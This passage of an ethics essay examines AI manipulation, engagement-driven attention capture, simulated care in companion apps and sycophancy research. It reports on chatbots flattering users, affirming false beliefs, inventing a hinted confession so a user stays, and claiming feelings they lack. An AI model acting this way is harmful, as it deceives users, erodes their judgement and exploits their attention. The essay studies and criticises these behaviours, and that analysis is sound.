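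Locating the fault in training is useful in practice because an investigator can examine what a company rewarded and which versions it tested, whereas nobody can inspect a language model to find out what it intended. But an incentive to influence people isn't wrong in itself. Developers may train an AI maths tutor to get pupils to finish their exercises, and it may do this by explaining things more clearly. We still need an account of which methods are objectionable. The incentive then helps to explain why a system uses those methods and who should answer for it. In that sense, a system can manipulate without having intentions, though only people can be to blame.

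### Manipulation as crossing a boundary

Some people who work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, would like a definition of manipulation that avoids judgements about reasons. One proposal defines manipulation as crossing the boundary between a person and the world. Its supporters use a concept from statistics called a Markov blanket to make this precise.

Let I stand for what is inside a person, such as her beliefs and desires, and E for everything outside. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket between them if, once we know B, learning about E tells us nothing more about I:

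P(I | B, E) = P(I | B)

For example, suppose a woman is in a sealed room and her only contact with the outside is a telephone. Talking with a caller changes what she thinks. But if we already knew exactly what sounds reached her, learning who made them wouldn't improve our predictions about her.

Real boundaries are messier, and they change over time. Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, therefore proposes to define the boundary of a living thing as an approximate, directed Markov blanket. "Directed" means that the model distinguishes influences coming in from influences going out. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* explains the idea with a human and an environment that each affect their own future, with a boundary between them. We could then say that something has crossed the boundary when the outside affects the inside without going through B. In symbols, this happens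 when the conditional mutual information

MI(I at t+1 ; E at t | I at t, B at t)

is greater than zero. This quantity measures how much the outside at one moment reveals about the inside at the next, beyond what we could already predict from the inside and the boundary.

The definition doesn't separate lies from honest speech, because both pass through the senses. If her ears are part of the blanket, a liar on the telephone doesn't cross it, since his words reach her in the same way as an honest caller's. Whether he is lying is a fact about the outside, and once we know what she heard, knowing this doesn't help us predict what she will believe. The definition would cover an implant that altered her moods directly, but nothing a chatbot could type.

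We could instead count any influence that passes through the boundary as manipulation. Then the liar manipulates her, but so does the friend who calls to warn her about a fire. A third option is to move the boundary inwards, so that it includes her capacity to think things over, and object only to influences that bypass that capacity. This is the bypassing-reason account in mathematical notation, and guilt trips are still a counterexample. Someone would also have to decide which variables represent thinking things over, which is the judgement that the mathematics was meant to replace.

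Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, made a different objection, reported in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, that Markov blankets can't easily follow things that move. If the variables describe small regions of space, a woman who walks across the room leaves her blanket behind. Demski repeated the argument in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) but later marked the post as no longer endorsed. Supporters can reply that a blanket doesn't have to be a fixed set of places, as long as the right statistical independence holds. This reply doesn't help with honest speech, which would be a problem even if the woman never moved.

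### Persuasive power is not evidence of manipulation

Even if AI systems can change people's minds better than experts can, that doesn't mean they are manipulating people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of this ability, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

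Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The 56 debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then moved opinions by 9.7 points, 4.1 less than the AI. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

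Hackenburg and colleagues also tested why the AI did better. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words on average, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that its advantage came from supplying more information faster, which was also the strategy they had told it to use.

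If the information was true and relevant, participants who changed their minds were responding to reasons, which is rational persuasion. If it was false or chosen to mislead, they were tricked, and the speed would have made it harder for them to check. The experiment shows how much damage a manipulative system could do, but participants' ratings would move the same way in both cases, so we would have to examine what the AI wrote to know whether it manipulated anyone.

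### The farewell and the coach

The accounts also disagree about THE FAREWELL, with its hint of a confession, and THE COACH, with the reproaches that the smoker asked for.

| Is it manipulation? | THE FAREWELL | THE COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Strictly, no, because she reads the message and decides; yes if any non-rational appeal counts | The same, because he also reads the messages and decides |
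| Trickery | Yes, if there is no confession until she asks for one | Only if it exaggerates the danger or shames him more than he deserves |
| Pressure | Hardly, since leaving costs her nothing | Yes, since every slip brings a reproach |
| Hidden influence | Yes, unless she sees what the message is for | No, since he asked for it |
| Indifference | Yes, if the company chose such replies only because users stay | Only if it uses whatever works, regardless of his reasons for quitting |
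| Crossing a boundary | No if words through the senses are allowed; yes if all outside influence counts | The same |

Accounts of manipulation based on pressure and on hidden influence give opposite results for the coach and the farewell. If manipulation depends on pressure, the coach is manipulative and the farewell barely is, although most people would probably object more to the farewell. Neither the boundary proposal nor the simpler versions of the view that manipulation bypasses reason can distinguish the two cases.

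The most plausible explanation of what is wrong with the farewell is that it tricks the woman. A language model usually has no confession prepared and would make one up only if she asked. Even if she knows the companion is a fictional character, this differs from a novelist ending a chapter with a secret, because a reader expects a cliffhanger and knows what it is for. The woman had said good night, and if the company trained the app to keep users from leaving, the secret appeared because she was about to go.

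The coach's case is harder to judge because he does apply pressure, which can be manipulative. But even if he manipulates the smoker, he doesn't necessarily wrong them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways manipulation might be acceptable. It may be wrong in one respect but outweighed by something more important, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb. Or it may not be wrong at all, as with a feint in football or a sad scene in a play.

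In another version of the encyclopedia's story, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Irving may be justified, but it would have been better to find another way. The smoker's case differs because he chose the method as well as the goal. He knows that the reproaches are coming and why, so using them looks more like the feint than like what Irving did. His request allows the coach to pressure him about cigarettes, but not to use the same shame to sell him a more expensive subscription, or to continue after he says to stop.

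## When holding attention wrongs the user

In THE LONG EVENING, a man asks for a recipe and is still chatting happily ninety minutes later. Nobody lies to him or pressures him, so on most accounts of manipulation nobody has manipulated him. Someone might still complain that the company took his attention, and that complaint can mean two things.

### Attention as a resource and as a capacity

Businesses sold attention long before computers. In the 1930s, magazine companies funded research that tracked readers' eyes to measure how much attention an advertisement drew at each size and position on the page (e-flux, 2026).

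In 1971 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described attention as something that information uses up. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes his essay at length. Simon argued that a world rich in information is short of attention, just as a world rich in rabbits is short of lettuce, and that readers bear most of the cost of information. He told friends to work out what the New York Times cost them, counting the time they spent reading it, and the answer usually alarmed them, though not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

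Simon concluded that a new information system saves attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. By that standard, a chatbot saves the user attention when it reduces forty emails to three lines, but demands more of it when it answers a request for a recipe with the history of the dish and two further questions.

James Williams, a former Google strategist who became a philosopher, worries instead in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) that people will lose the ability to direct their own lives. He quotes Simon with approval, but compares the problem to the video game Tetris, in which the player stacks falling blocks. The player loses because the blocks fall faster and faster until they can't be steered, not because the supply is endless.

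In the chapter *The Citizen is the Product*, Williams distinguishes three levels of attention. The "spotlight" is the moment-to-moment awareness that lets us do what we want, such as follow a recipe. The "starlight" lets us pursue longer-term goals and be who we want to be, such as a father who reads to his children. The "daylight" is the set of abilities, such as reflection and reasoning, that let us work out what to want. An app might interrupt a man's cooking, fill the evenings he meant to spend with his children, or keep him so occupied that he stops reflecting on what he wants. Williams offers the levels as a way of thinking, not as a scientific claim, so we can use them to sort complaints but not to show that an app caused the harm.

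If attention is a resource, as Simon holds, the user's complaint is that he got too little for the attention he gave, and a better product would fix that. Williams treats attention as a capacity, so on his view the complaint is that the user wasn't the one directing it. A tax form that takes three hours wastes a great deal of attention, but the taxpayer knows throughout what she is doing and why. A phone that buzzes every few minutes may take only seconds each time and still prevent its owner from finishing a page. The man with the recipe had a pleasant evening, so he has little to complain of on Simon's view, but on Williams's view we would also need to know whether he decided to stay.

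However, Tetris is a better comparison for social media than for chatbots, because a chatbot sends one reply at a time and waits as long as the user likes. Even for social media, Carrigan (2018), in *a DDoS attack on the human will*, rejects the idea of a concerted effort to overwhelm people, and notes that overpowering users might be against the companies' interests. If the man with the recipe lost control of his evening, it was because he was comfortable, not because of the chatbot's speed.

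### How a product learns to hold people

A company that wants people to like its app can't measure liking directly, so it counts engagement, such as minutes, messages or return visits. This is reasonable at first, because people do come back to things that help them. The team then tests each change on a random group of users and keeps it if they engage more than everyone else, even if nobody knows why. If each successful change adds 2% to the time people spend, 35 of them will double it.

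Total time spent combines minutes people are glad of with minutes they aren't. Suppose that clearer answers would add one welcome minute a day, while ending every reply with a teasing question would add three unwelcome minutes and remove one welcome minute, because people tire before they reach the useful part. The teasing question raises the total by two minutes and clearer answers raise it by only one, even though the question leaves users worse off. The team sees usage rise and concludes that people love the product. After a few years, the app may be full of features that exploit boredom or loneliness, though nobody intended that.

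Software can do the same thing faster. A recommendation system predicts which video will keep a particular user watching, shows it to her, and adjusts its predictions based on what she does. *Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) describes a cycle in which platforms capture attention and extract data, which help them capture more attention. In *The Ground of First Struggle*, another chapter of his book, Williams attributes the harm to technologies that work exactly as designed.

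A company's measure of success can differ from its customers' goals and do no harm, as long as the easiest way to raise it is to give people what they came for. Nobody goes to a restaurant to increase its takings, but people still eat well there. *Stand out of our Light* points out that nobody wakes up wondering how much time they can possibly spend on social media that day, but it overstates the case when it treats the use of that measure as proof of a conflict.

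A chatbot has more ways to hold a user's attention than a feed does. A feed can only choose among things other people have made, while a chatbot can write something new for one user at one moment. If it has a memory, it can bring up the sick dog she mentioned earlier. A companion app that sends messages first can learn when she tends to answer. On a feed, her unhappiness has to be inferred from her clicks, but she tells the chatbot about it directly, and it can fit its next reply to her mood. Unlike feed users, many chatbot users also say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to answer.

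Whether a company uses these abilities to prolong conversations depends partly on how it earns money. Every reply uses computing power, which the company pays for, so a company that charges a flat monthly fee may lose money when a subscriber chats for longer. A company that sells extra messages or shows advertisements gains from each additional exchange. An AI's ability to hold people's attention therefore doesn't prove that its developer trained it to do so.

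### The claim that attachment is replacing attention

The Center for Humane Technology, an American organisation known for criticising social media, argues in *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) that social media made a commodity of people's attention and that chatbots are doing the same to their capacity to bond. The idea comes from the researcher Zak Stein, who uses "attachment" to mean the system that ties infants to their caregivers and shapes their later relationships. He therefore thinks that giving up an AI companion is more like leaving a bad relationship than detoxing from a drug, and that people who do it will grieve.

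Stein's conclusions go further than his evidence. He has analysed dozens of cases, read transcripts and interviewed people whose lives went badly wrong. He is also working with researchers at the University of North Carolina to gather more accounts, and their website invites people who have suffered distress to send in their stories. This evidence can show that serious harm occurs and suggest how it happens, but it can't show how common the harm is, because people a chatbot hasn't harmed have little reason to write in.

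Stein's larger claim, in Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, is that millions of people are developing attachment disorders too mild for a diagnosis. The article names no study that counted them. Stein defines such a disorder as, basically, preferring intimate relationships with machines to those with humans. By that definition, everyone with the preference has the disorder, even if it doesn't harm them. His explanation for the most severe cases involves mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when we act and when we watch others act. He suggests that spending hours trying to read a mind that isn't there may disturb a person's hold on reality. He calls this a hypothesis, and neuroscientists disagree about how much mirror neurons contribute to understanding other people's minds.

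Some readers of the Center for Humane Technology newsletter objected in the comments. Stein says that a companion will never push back, but one user said they had trained theirs to do so and that it had strengthened their human relationships. A therapist argued that companions sell because people were already lonely. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but the user's account, if true, is enough to refute "never", and the therapist's point would also explain why loneliness and heavy use go together. Georgetown University's Berkley Center reports that correlation in arguing that an attention economy is turning into an attachment economy.

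In *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari warn that people worry too much about AI escaping human control and too little about AI seducing them. They analysed a million ChatGPT interaction logs and found that sexual role-play was the second most popular use. Anthropic found hardly any in conversations with Claude, so the result evidently depends on whose conversations are studied. Popularity also doesn't prove addiction, which would require evidence that people tried to stop and couldn't. Pataranutaporn and Mahari call for research because, as they admit, nobody fully understands the risks yet.

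The commercial reasoning behind the claim is still plausible. Someone who has grown fond of a companion comes back without a notification, so a company that profits from return visits profits from fondness. That makes attachment a way of holding attention rather than a new market that has replaced the old one. But users may find a companion harder to leave than a video app, because deleting it can feel like abandoning someone rather than losing some entertainment.

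### Why capture might be wrong

The argument that capturing attention wrongs people has three premises: people have a claim to direct their own attention, the product's design prevents them from doing so, and the benefit goes to someone else.

For the first premise, Williams draws on John Stuart Mill, who placed liberty of thought and feeling at the centre of human freedom, along with the liberty to plan one's life to suit one's character. The claim has to be a claim to remain able to turn away. If it were a claim that nobody may compete for our attention, every busker would wrong the people who walk past him.

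The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. An example from Williams's schooldays helps test it. He had loaded Tetris onto his calculator and began opening it in class without deciding to. His marks fell, he was ashamed, and he kept playing to escape the shame. He had lost control of his attention in the sense he describes, yet he insists that it was nobody else's fault. A person can therefore lose control without being wronged. Williams would have been wronged only if someone else had helped to defeat his control, or had at least found out that a product was doing so and left it alone.

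The third premise, about profit, matters less than it seems. A person who kept a friend talking all night out of spite would wrong him without gaining anything. But profit explains why a company would keep a feature that users regret, and it makes the arrangement exploitative as well as harmful.

One objection is that good things absorb people too. A reader stays up until three with a novel, and friends talk until the last bus has gone. Novelists want to absorb their readers, and Dickens and other Victorian novelists ended serial instalments on cliffhangers so that people would buy the next one. If absorbing people were wrong in itself, these novelists would have wronged their readers.

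Novels and friends also hold people's attention, which shows that holding attention isn't wrong in itself. People often choose to be absorbed, and losing track of time is part of the pleasure. But the comparison doesn't answer the narrower argument that it is wrong to defeat someone's control over their attention. A novel stays the same whether or not its reader is trying to put it down. A friend does respond when someone gets up to leave, but a good friend will send them home on hearing that they have an early start. An app trained for engagement can also respond to an attempt to leave, and, like a needy friend, it may do so by becoming harder to leave.

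### Regret, stopping and disclosure

One test for telling capture from ordinary absorption is whether people regret the time afterwards. It is easy to apply, since a company could ask users the next morning, and it respects their own judgement of what matters. But people also regret late nights with friends when they have a headache, and Williams regretted the time he spent on his calculator. People can also fail to feel regret when they should. Williams argues that paying attention to one thing means giving up whatever we would otherwise have done, such as talking with an anxious child. A mother who never thought of having that talk won't regret missing it. Regret is a fair sign that someone gave up too much, but it is weak evidence of who was responsible.

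Ease of stopping is a better test of whether someone is still in control. On its own, it would also count against gripping novels and happy marriages, which are also hard to leave, so the product has to be compared with a version that lacks the suspect feature. If people leave easily once the company removes the feature, and they enjoyed themselves no less, the feature was holding them without giving them anything. The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues came close to this, since participants stayed without enjoying it. The test misses users who could stop at any moment but don't notice that they might want to.

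A feature passes the disclosure test if users would still accept it after the company told them plainly what it is for. Cliffhangers and the reproaches in THE COACH pass easily because the people they affect already know their purpose. A user might feel differently about her app asking about her day if she learned that it does so because the question adds eleven minutes to the average conversation.

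Williams, making a different point, notes that if a satnav kept taking its owner to the wrong part of town, the owner would return it to the shop. People put up with the equivalent from their phones, which Williams finds curious. They may have decided that the bargain is fair, or they may be resigned to it or unable to stop. So if users accept a feature after learning how it works, their acceptance is good evidence only when they can easily stop using it. Refusal is much stronger evidence, because a feature that users would reject if they understood it depends on their ignorance.

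The man in THE LONG EVENING does well on most of these tests. He is happy now and will probably have no regrets tomorrow, unless he forgot something like phoning his sister. He can close the laptop whenever he likes, although he may not have noticed the time. The disclosure test depends on why the assistant ends its replies with questions. If it does so because people who rated its answers found the questions helpful, he wouldn't mind. But the company may have found that the questions made the answers no better and kept them because they lengthened conversations. If he would object to that, the company wronged him, though only slightly, since it took up part of one evening that he enjoyed. The same practice applied to millions of users every night would be more serious.

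### A right to attention

Williams wants societies to recognise a "freedom of attention", which he regards as a precondition of free speech. In *Extracts from Stand Out of Our Light*, he rejects the usual advice that users should adapt, unplug or take media literacy classes to cope with systems that work against them. Carrigan thinks Williams gives attention too large a role by making it the struggle on which all other politics depends, which reduces politics to what technology firms do to our minds. One can accept that criticism and still think people deserve some legal protection.

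Some laws already protect people's attention. Many countries let people put their number on a list that telemarketers may not call, and France gives employees a right to disconnect from work messages outside working hours. These rules cover contact that people didn't invite, so they would not help the man with the recipe, who opened the assistant himself and enjoyed what it wrote.

A general right to attention would be hard to enforce because a court would have to tell ninety captured minutes from ninety chosen ones, and the company holds the evidence that could distinguish them, such as its test results. A time limit would be simple to check, but it would also cut off people who chose to spend the time, such as a widower in the middle of his evening. If the law forbade training an AI to maximize minutes of use, a company could train it for "satisfaction" and measure satisfaction by whether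 people came back. And if users could waive the right, most would do so by clicking a button on the first day.

Stein instead proposes rules for designers. AI tools should keep to a narrow subject, leave praise and affection to humans, and be boring, meaning never more engaging than real people. The last rule is too blunt. A maths tutor that holds a bored pupil's interest better than her teacher does is doing its job, and the widower has no real people within reach to compare his AI with.

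Narrower duties would be easier to check. A regulator could require companies to record what they train and test for, and disclose it in a sentence that users will see. It could require a setting that makes an assistant answer the question and stop. It could also forbid features triggered by a user trying to leave. An inspector could test for these by saying goodbye in a few hundred conversations and reading the replies.

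## Simulated care, flattery and deception

Companion apps keep people using them partly by seeming to care about them. When a user writes that her father has died, the app replies that it is so sorry and asks what he was like. A week later, if it stores past conversations, it asks how the funeral went. Some critics object that the app deceives her because it is only imitating concern. Others object that such apps are too kind and flatter people when they need the truth, an objection that would apply even if the app really cared.

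### Recognising, expressing and having an emotion

Recognising an emotion, expressing it and having it can occur separately in people, so we can't assume that a machine which does one also does the others. A doctor can recognise that a patient is frightened without being frightened herself. An actor playing Othello may express jealousy he doesn't have, and a grieving man can keep a straight face at a funeral.

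Chatbots can recognise and express emotions, at least in a loose sense. From a message like "fine, whatever, do what you want", a chatbot can usually tell that the writer isn't fine, and it can reply as a sympathetic person might. Nobody knows whether any chatbot has emotions. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness and checked AI systems for them. They judged that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features. The theories are disputed, and models have changed a great deal since.

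Asking a model whether it has feelings doesn't help. It learned to talk about feelings from people who have them, and its developers may have trained it to claim or deny having any, so it would probably give the same answer whether or not it had them. Looking inside the model tells us more, because researchers can find a pattern of activity that accompanies some behaviour and then change the behaviour by strengthening or weakening the pattern. Yang, Zehr and colleagues did this with sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). A similar pattern for sadness would show that something in the model affects its behaviour in some of the ways sadness affects people's, but not that the model feels sad.

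Some claims that AI companions make are false whether or not the AI has feelings. "I've been thinking about you all day" is untrue of a typical chatbot, which computes nothing about the user between messages. The same model may also play a devoted husband for one customer and a sneering vampire for another, so even if it has feelings, we can't learn what they are from the character's lines.

### The deception argument

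The argument that simulated care is deceptive has three premises: the system displays care, it has none, and the display leads the user to respond as she would to someone who cared. The conclusion is that the system, or the company behind it, deceives her.

Robert and Linda Sparrow made an early version of this objection in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), an article on robots that look after old people. They argue that if an old woman is happier because she thinks a robot is fond of her, her happiness rests on a delusion, and that it is wrong to create such a delusion deliberately. In their view, people want others to care about them, not just to feel cared about. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, shares this worry. In *Alone Together* (2011), she describes an old woman, estranged from her son, who found comfort in stroking a robot seal called Paro. Turkle was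 troubled because the seal understood nothing the woman told it, and she fears that people will come to settle for a performance of connection.

Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) similarly argue in *Tool or Companion?* that a chatbot's fluent, apparently empathic replies lead people to treat it as a social being. They call this misleading and say it can affect even people who use a chatbot mainly for practical tasks.

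The premises don't fully support the conclusion. Someone who has been deceived has a false belief, but people can respond to a thing without believing anything false about it. For example, a man may flinch at a rubber spider he put in the drawer himself. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that chatbots invite users to experience their output as if an agent had produced it, whether or not those users believe the system is conscious. The deception argument therefore works for users who think the app loves them, but it needs another premise to cover everyone else.

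The philosopher John Danaher objects to the argument for a different reason. He points out that we can't look into our friends' minds either, so we judge whether they care by what they consistently say and do. If a robot consistently behaved like a friend, we would have the same grounds for calling it one. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), he argues that a robot's display of feeling isn't deceptive merely because the robot may feel nothing. He is more concerned about displays that conceal something real, as when a robot turns its head away but keeps recording.

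One could reply to Danaher that, besides how our friends behave, we know that they are built like us and that no company trained them to sound fond of us. Current companions would struggle to pass even Danaher's own test, because friends do more than talk. A worried friend phones when you have been silent for a week, and doesn't stop because you can't pay. Klenk describes a woman whose old friend, a chatbot, became forgetful and shallow until the problem was fixed, which is not how human friends recover from a bad patch.

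Danaher's point about concealment also suggests a better version of the deception argument. If a companion says "I'd love to hear more" only because the line lengthens conversations, its expression of affection hides a commercial purpose, which is deceptive whether or not the model feels anything.

Another reply is that users treat the whole thing as fiction. Readers cry over Anna Karenina without believing she existed, and the philosopher Kendall Walton explained this as a game of make-believe. In *Social Robots, Fiction, and Sentimentality* (2016), Raffaele Rodogno used the comparison with fiction to defend people who enjoy robots like Paro. The comparison fits a user who is writing a vampire romance with an app, but it is less convincing when the app asks about her biopsy results, because her answer isn't part of a story.

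### Attachment without illusion, and the limits of labels

James Muldoon based his book *Love Machines* on years of interviews with people who use AI companions and therapy bots. According to an article by IBM, most of them knew they were talking to software. They told him, "I know it's just AI", but said this didn't stop them having feelings. A smaller number believed the AI was sentient or guided by God.

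Muldoon calls one of the women Lily. Her AI companion, Colin, suggested that she buy a ring to show other people that she belonged to him, and she did. She eventually left her husband of twenty years. Later, when she was with a new human partner, she said Colin had taught her how to love again.

We can't use Muldoon's interviews to estimate how often knowing the truth prevents attachment, since people who lost interest when they remembered they were talking to software would be less likely to end up in his sample. The interviews do show that attachment doesn't require a false belief, so the deception argument can't explain what, if anything, went wrong for these users. The comparison with fiction also has a problem, because Lily bought a ring and left her husband in real life.

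A label saying "You are talking to an AI" helps a caller who thinks he has reached a human adviser, and a similar notice would help someone whose partner lets an AI assistant write her messages. But most of Muldoon's interviewees already know they are talking to an AI. Their feelings persist anyway, much as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. Someone who has measured the lines can still cut a board to the right length, so we might hope that a label would protect people's decisions even if it didn't change their feelings.

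Telling people that advice comes from an AI may not protect them from flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, showed 801 people advice about a quarrel, telling some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but flattering advice affected their view of the quarrel just as much. Warnings about flattery may not work either. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a paper by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues titled *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*.

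Labels are still worth having because they are easy to add and correct a mistake that some people make. But a company can't answer the complaint about flattery by pointing to a label.

### How training produces warmth and flattery

Developers who train a chatbot on ratings often train a second program to predict which of two answers raters will pick. They use this program to score the chatbot's answers, and adjust the chatbot to score higher. If raters like answers that begin "That sounds really hard" or tell them they were right, the chatbot will learn to write them. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve people's well-being, argues that models trained like this learn to confuse supporting someone emotionally with endorsing what they think.

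Yang and colleagues doubt that ratings are the main cause. They tested three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Such models learn to continue ordinary text, then to imitate example conversations, before developers train them on preferences. Before preference training, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have afterward, on all three tests. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues therefore place more of the responsibility on the developers who choose the training material than on users' tastes.

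These results may not hold for the largest commercial models, which learn from far more feedback. Ratings could also have an indirect effect, because developers often use older chatbots to write the example conversations, and those chatbots may have learned from ratings to flatter. But a company that wants less flattery evidently has to change more than the last step of training.

### Models trained to be warmer

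If flattery comes with warmth, training a model to sound warmer should also make it agree with users' mistakes more often. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o. They told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real user conversations in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained the five models on the rewritten replies and asked them questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

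The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question. In one example, a user who feels down about everything says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and tells him he is right. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily have missed the problem.

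The training itself, rather than the warmth, might have damaged the models. To check this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes this explanation. It reports further controls on ShareGPT, the public collection from which Ibrahim and colleagues took their conversations, and attributes much of the damage to the change in training material. The cold models seem to be evidence against this, although their short, plain answers may have offset some of the damage. But the paper also found that rewarding a model for empathy made it worse at recalling facts and less honest about beliefs. The trade-off is probably real but smaller than the first experiment suggests.

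The link between agreeableness and sycophancy also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) describes an experiment in which 13 openly available models played agreeable and disagreeable characters. In some models the agreeable characters were more sycophantic, but in others the link was missing or reversed. Good nurses are both kind and accurate, and these experiments don't show that a chatbot can't be.

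### Flattering advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues studied chatbots that tell people they behaved well, which is usually more serious than flattery that leads to a wrong trivia answer. They first gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models approved of the user's actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided against the user, the models still took the user's side in 51% of cases.

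The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined a quarrel that the forum had judged to be their own fault, and read advice that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, those who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make things better. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given flattery.

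Flattering replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be how they caused harm. Participants still rated these replies as better and were more willing to use the same adviser again. Some called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". A company that trains chatbots on ratings or return visits would therefore reward flattery.

The experiments have limits. They compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies for approval, so a neutral condition would be hard to create. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made peace. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who was at fault, and people who owed no apology lost nothing by not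 offering one. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because the forum had already judged who was at fault.

Flattery may have less effect on choices that don't involve a quarrel. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that even chatbots made especially sycophantic didn't polarise people's choices. Flattery may have more effect in quarrels because the chatbot is given only one side of the story and the user badly wants to be right.

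### Whether newer models still flatter

Ibrahim and colleagues used models from 2024, and several of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested are at least as old. Recent models do very well on the older kind of test, which checks, for example, whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports 24 failure rates for three recent models, and 22 of them are 0%. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 answered open-ended requests for advice, it validated the user in 80% of its answers, compared with 30% for human advisers. That test had only ten questions, so the exact figures mean little, but it suggests that models have learned not to agree with obvious factual errors but still tell people that their feelings are entirely justified.

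Larger comparisons also suggest that sycophancy persists. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that every model it tested was sycophantic, with no significant rise or fall since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini models, found that more sycophantic answers tended to be less truthful, and that this link was stronger in later generations.

Anthropic reports some progress. Its classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back. Anthropic trained newer models on practice conversations built around this weakness. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test that began with real conversations where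 earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude graded the test, and Anthropic acknowledges that other changes between the versions may explain the improvement. Still, the result suggests that developers can reduce flattery if they try. These tests all measure what newer models write, so they don't show whether people who take their advice are still less willing to apologise.

### Three different wrongs

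The complaint that simulated care is fake can refer to three different wrongs.

A companion app that tells a user it thought about her all day may lead her to believe something false. Huang and colleagues review earlier research which found that people who come to see a chatbot as having real needs can feel obliged to look after it. Someone who stays up late so that her app won't be lonely gives up sleep because of a false belief. The company wrongs her if it causes that belief, or if it notices it and says nothing. Honest labels can help, as can training the app not to make false claims about itself.

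**Misplaced emotion.** Gratitude is the right response to someone who sits up with you through a bad night. A woman who feels grateful to an app may be misdirecting that emotion, even if she believes nothing false about the app. Whether she is depends partly on whether the model has any goodwill towards her, so this is the one complaint that we can't settle without knowing more about what models feel. But misplaced emotion isn't a wrong in itself. Nobody has wronged people who are fond of old cars or cry at films. It becomes a wrong when somebody exploits it, for example by raising the app's price because users would feel guilty about leaving.

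**Comfort in place of correction.** A person who has treated her sister badly may need to be told so, and if an app soothes her instead, she loses the chance to put things right. This can happen even if she knows what the app is, and whether or not the app has feelings, since a doting human friend can do the same damage. *Position* describes much worse cases, in which users were frightened or unsure about their own strange ideas. The chatbot kept affirming the ideas when it could have suggested an ordinary explanation, and the users took its supportive phrases as confirmation.

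The evidence is strongest for this last wrong, and labels do the least to prevent it. But not all comfort gets in the way of the truth. When the widower says that he misses his wife, there is nothing to correct, so a kind reply doesn't mislead him. If he mentions a pain in his chest and the AI comforts him by saying that he is probably just tired, he could put off getting help and die.

### When the coach may appeal to feelings

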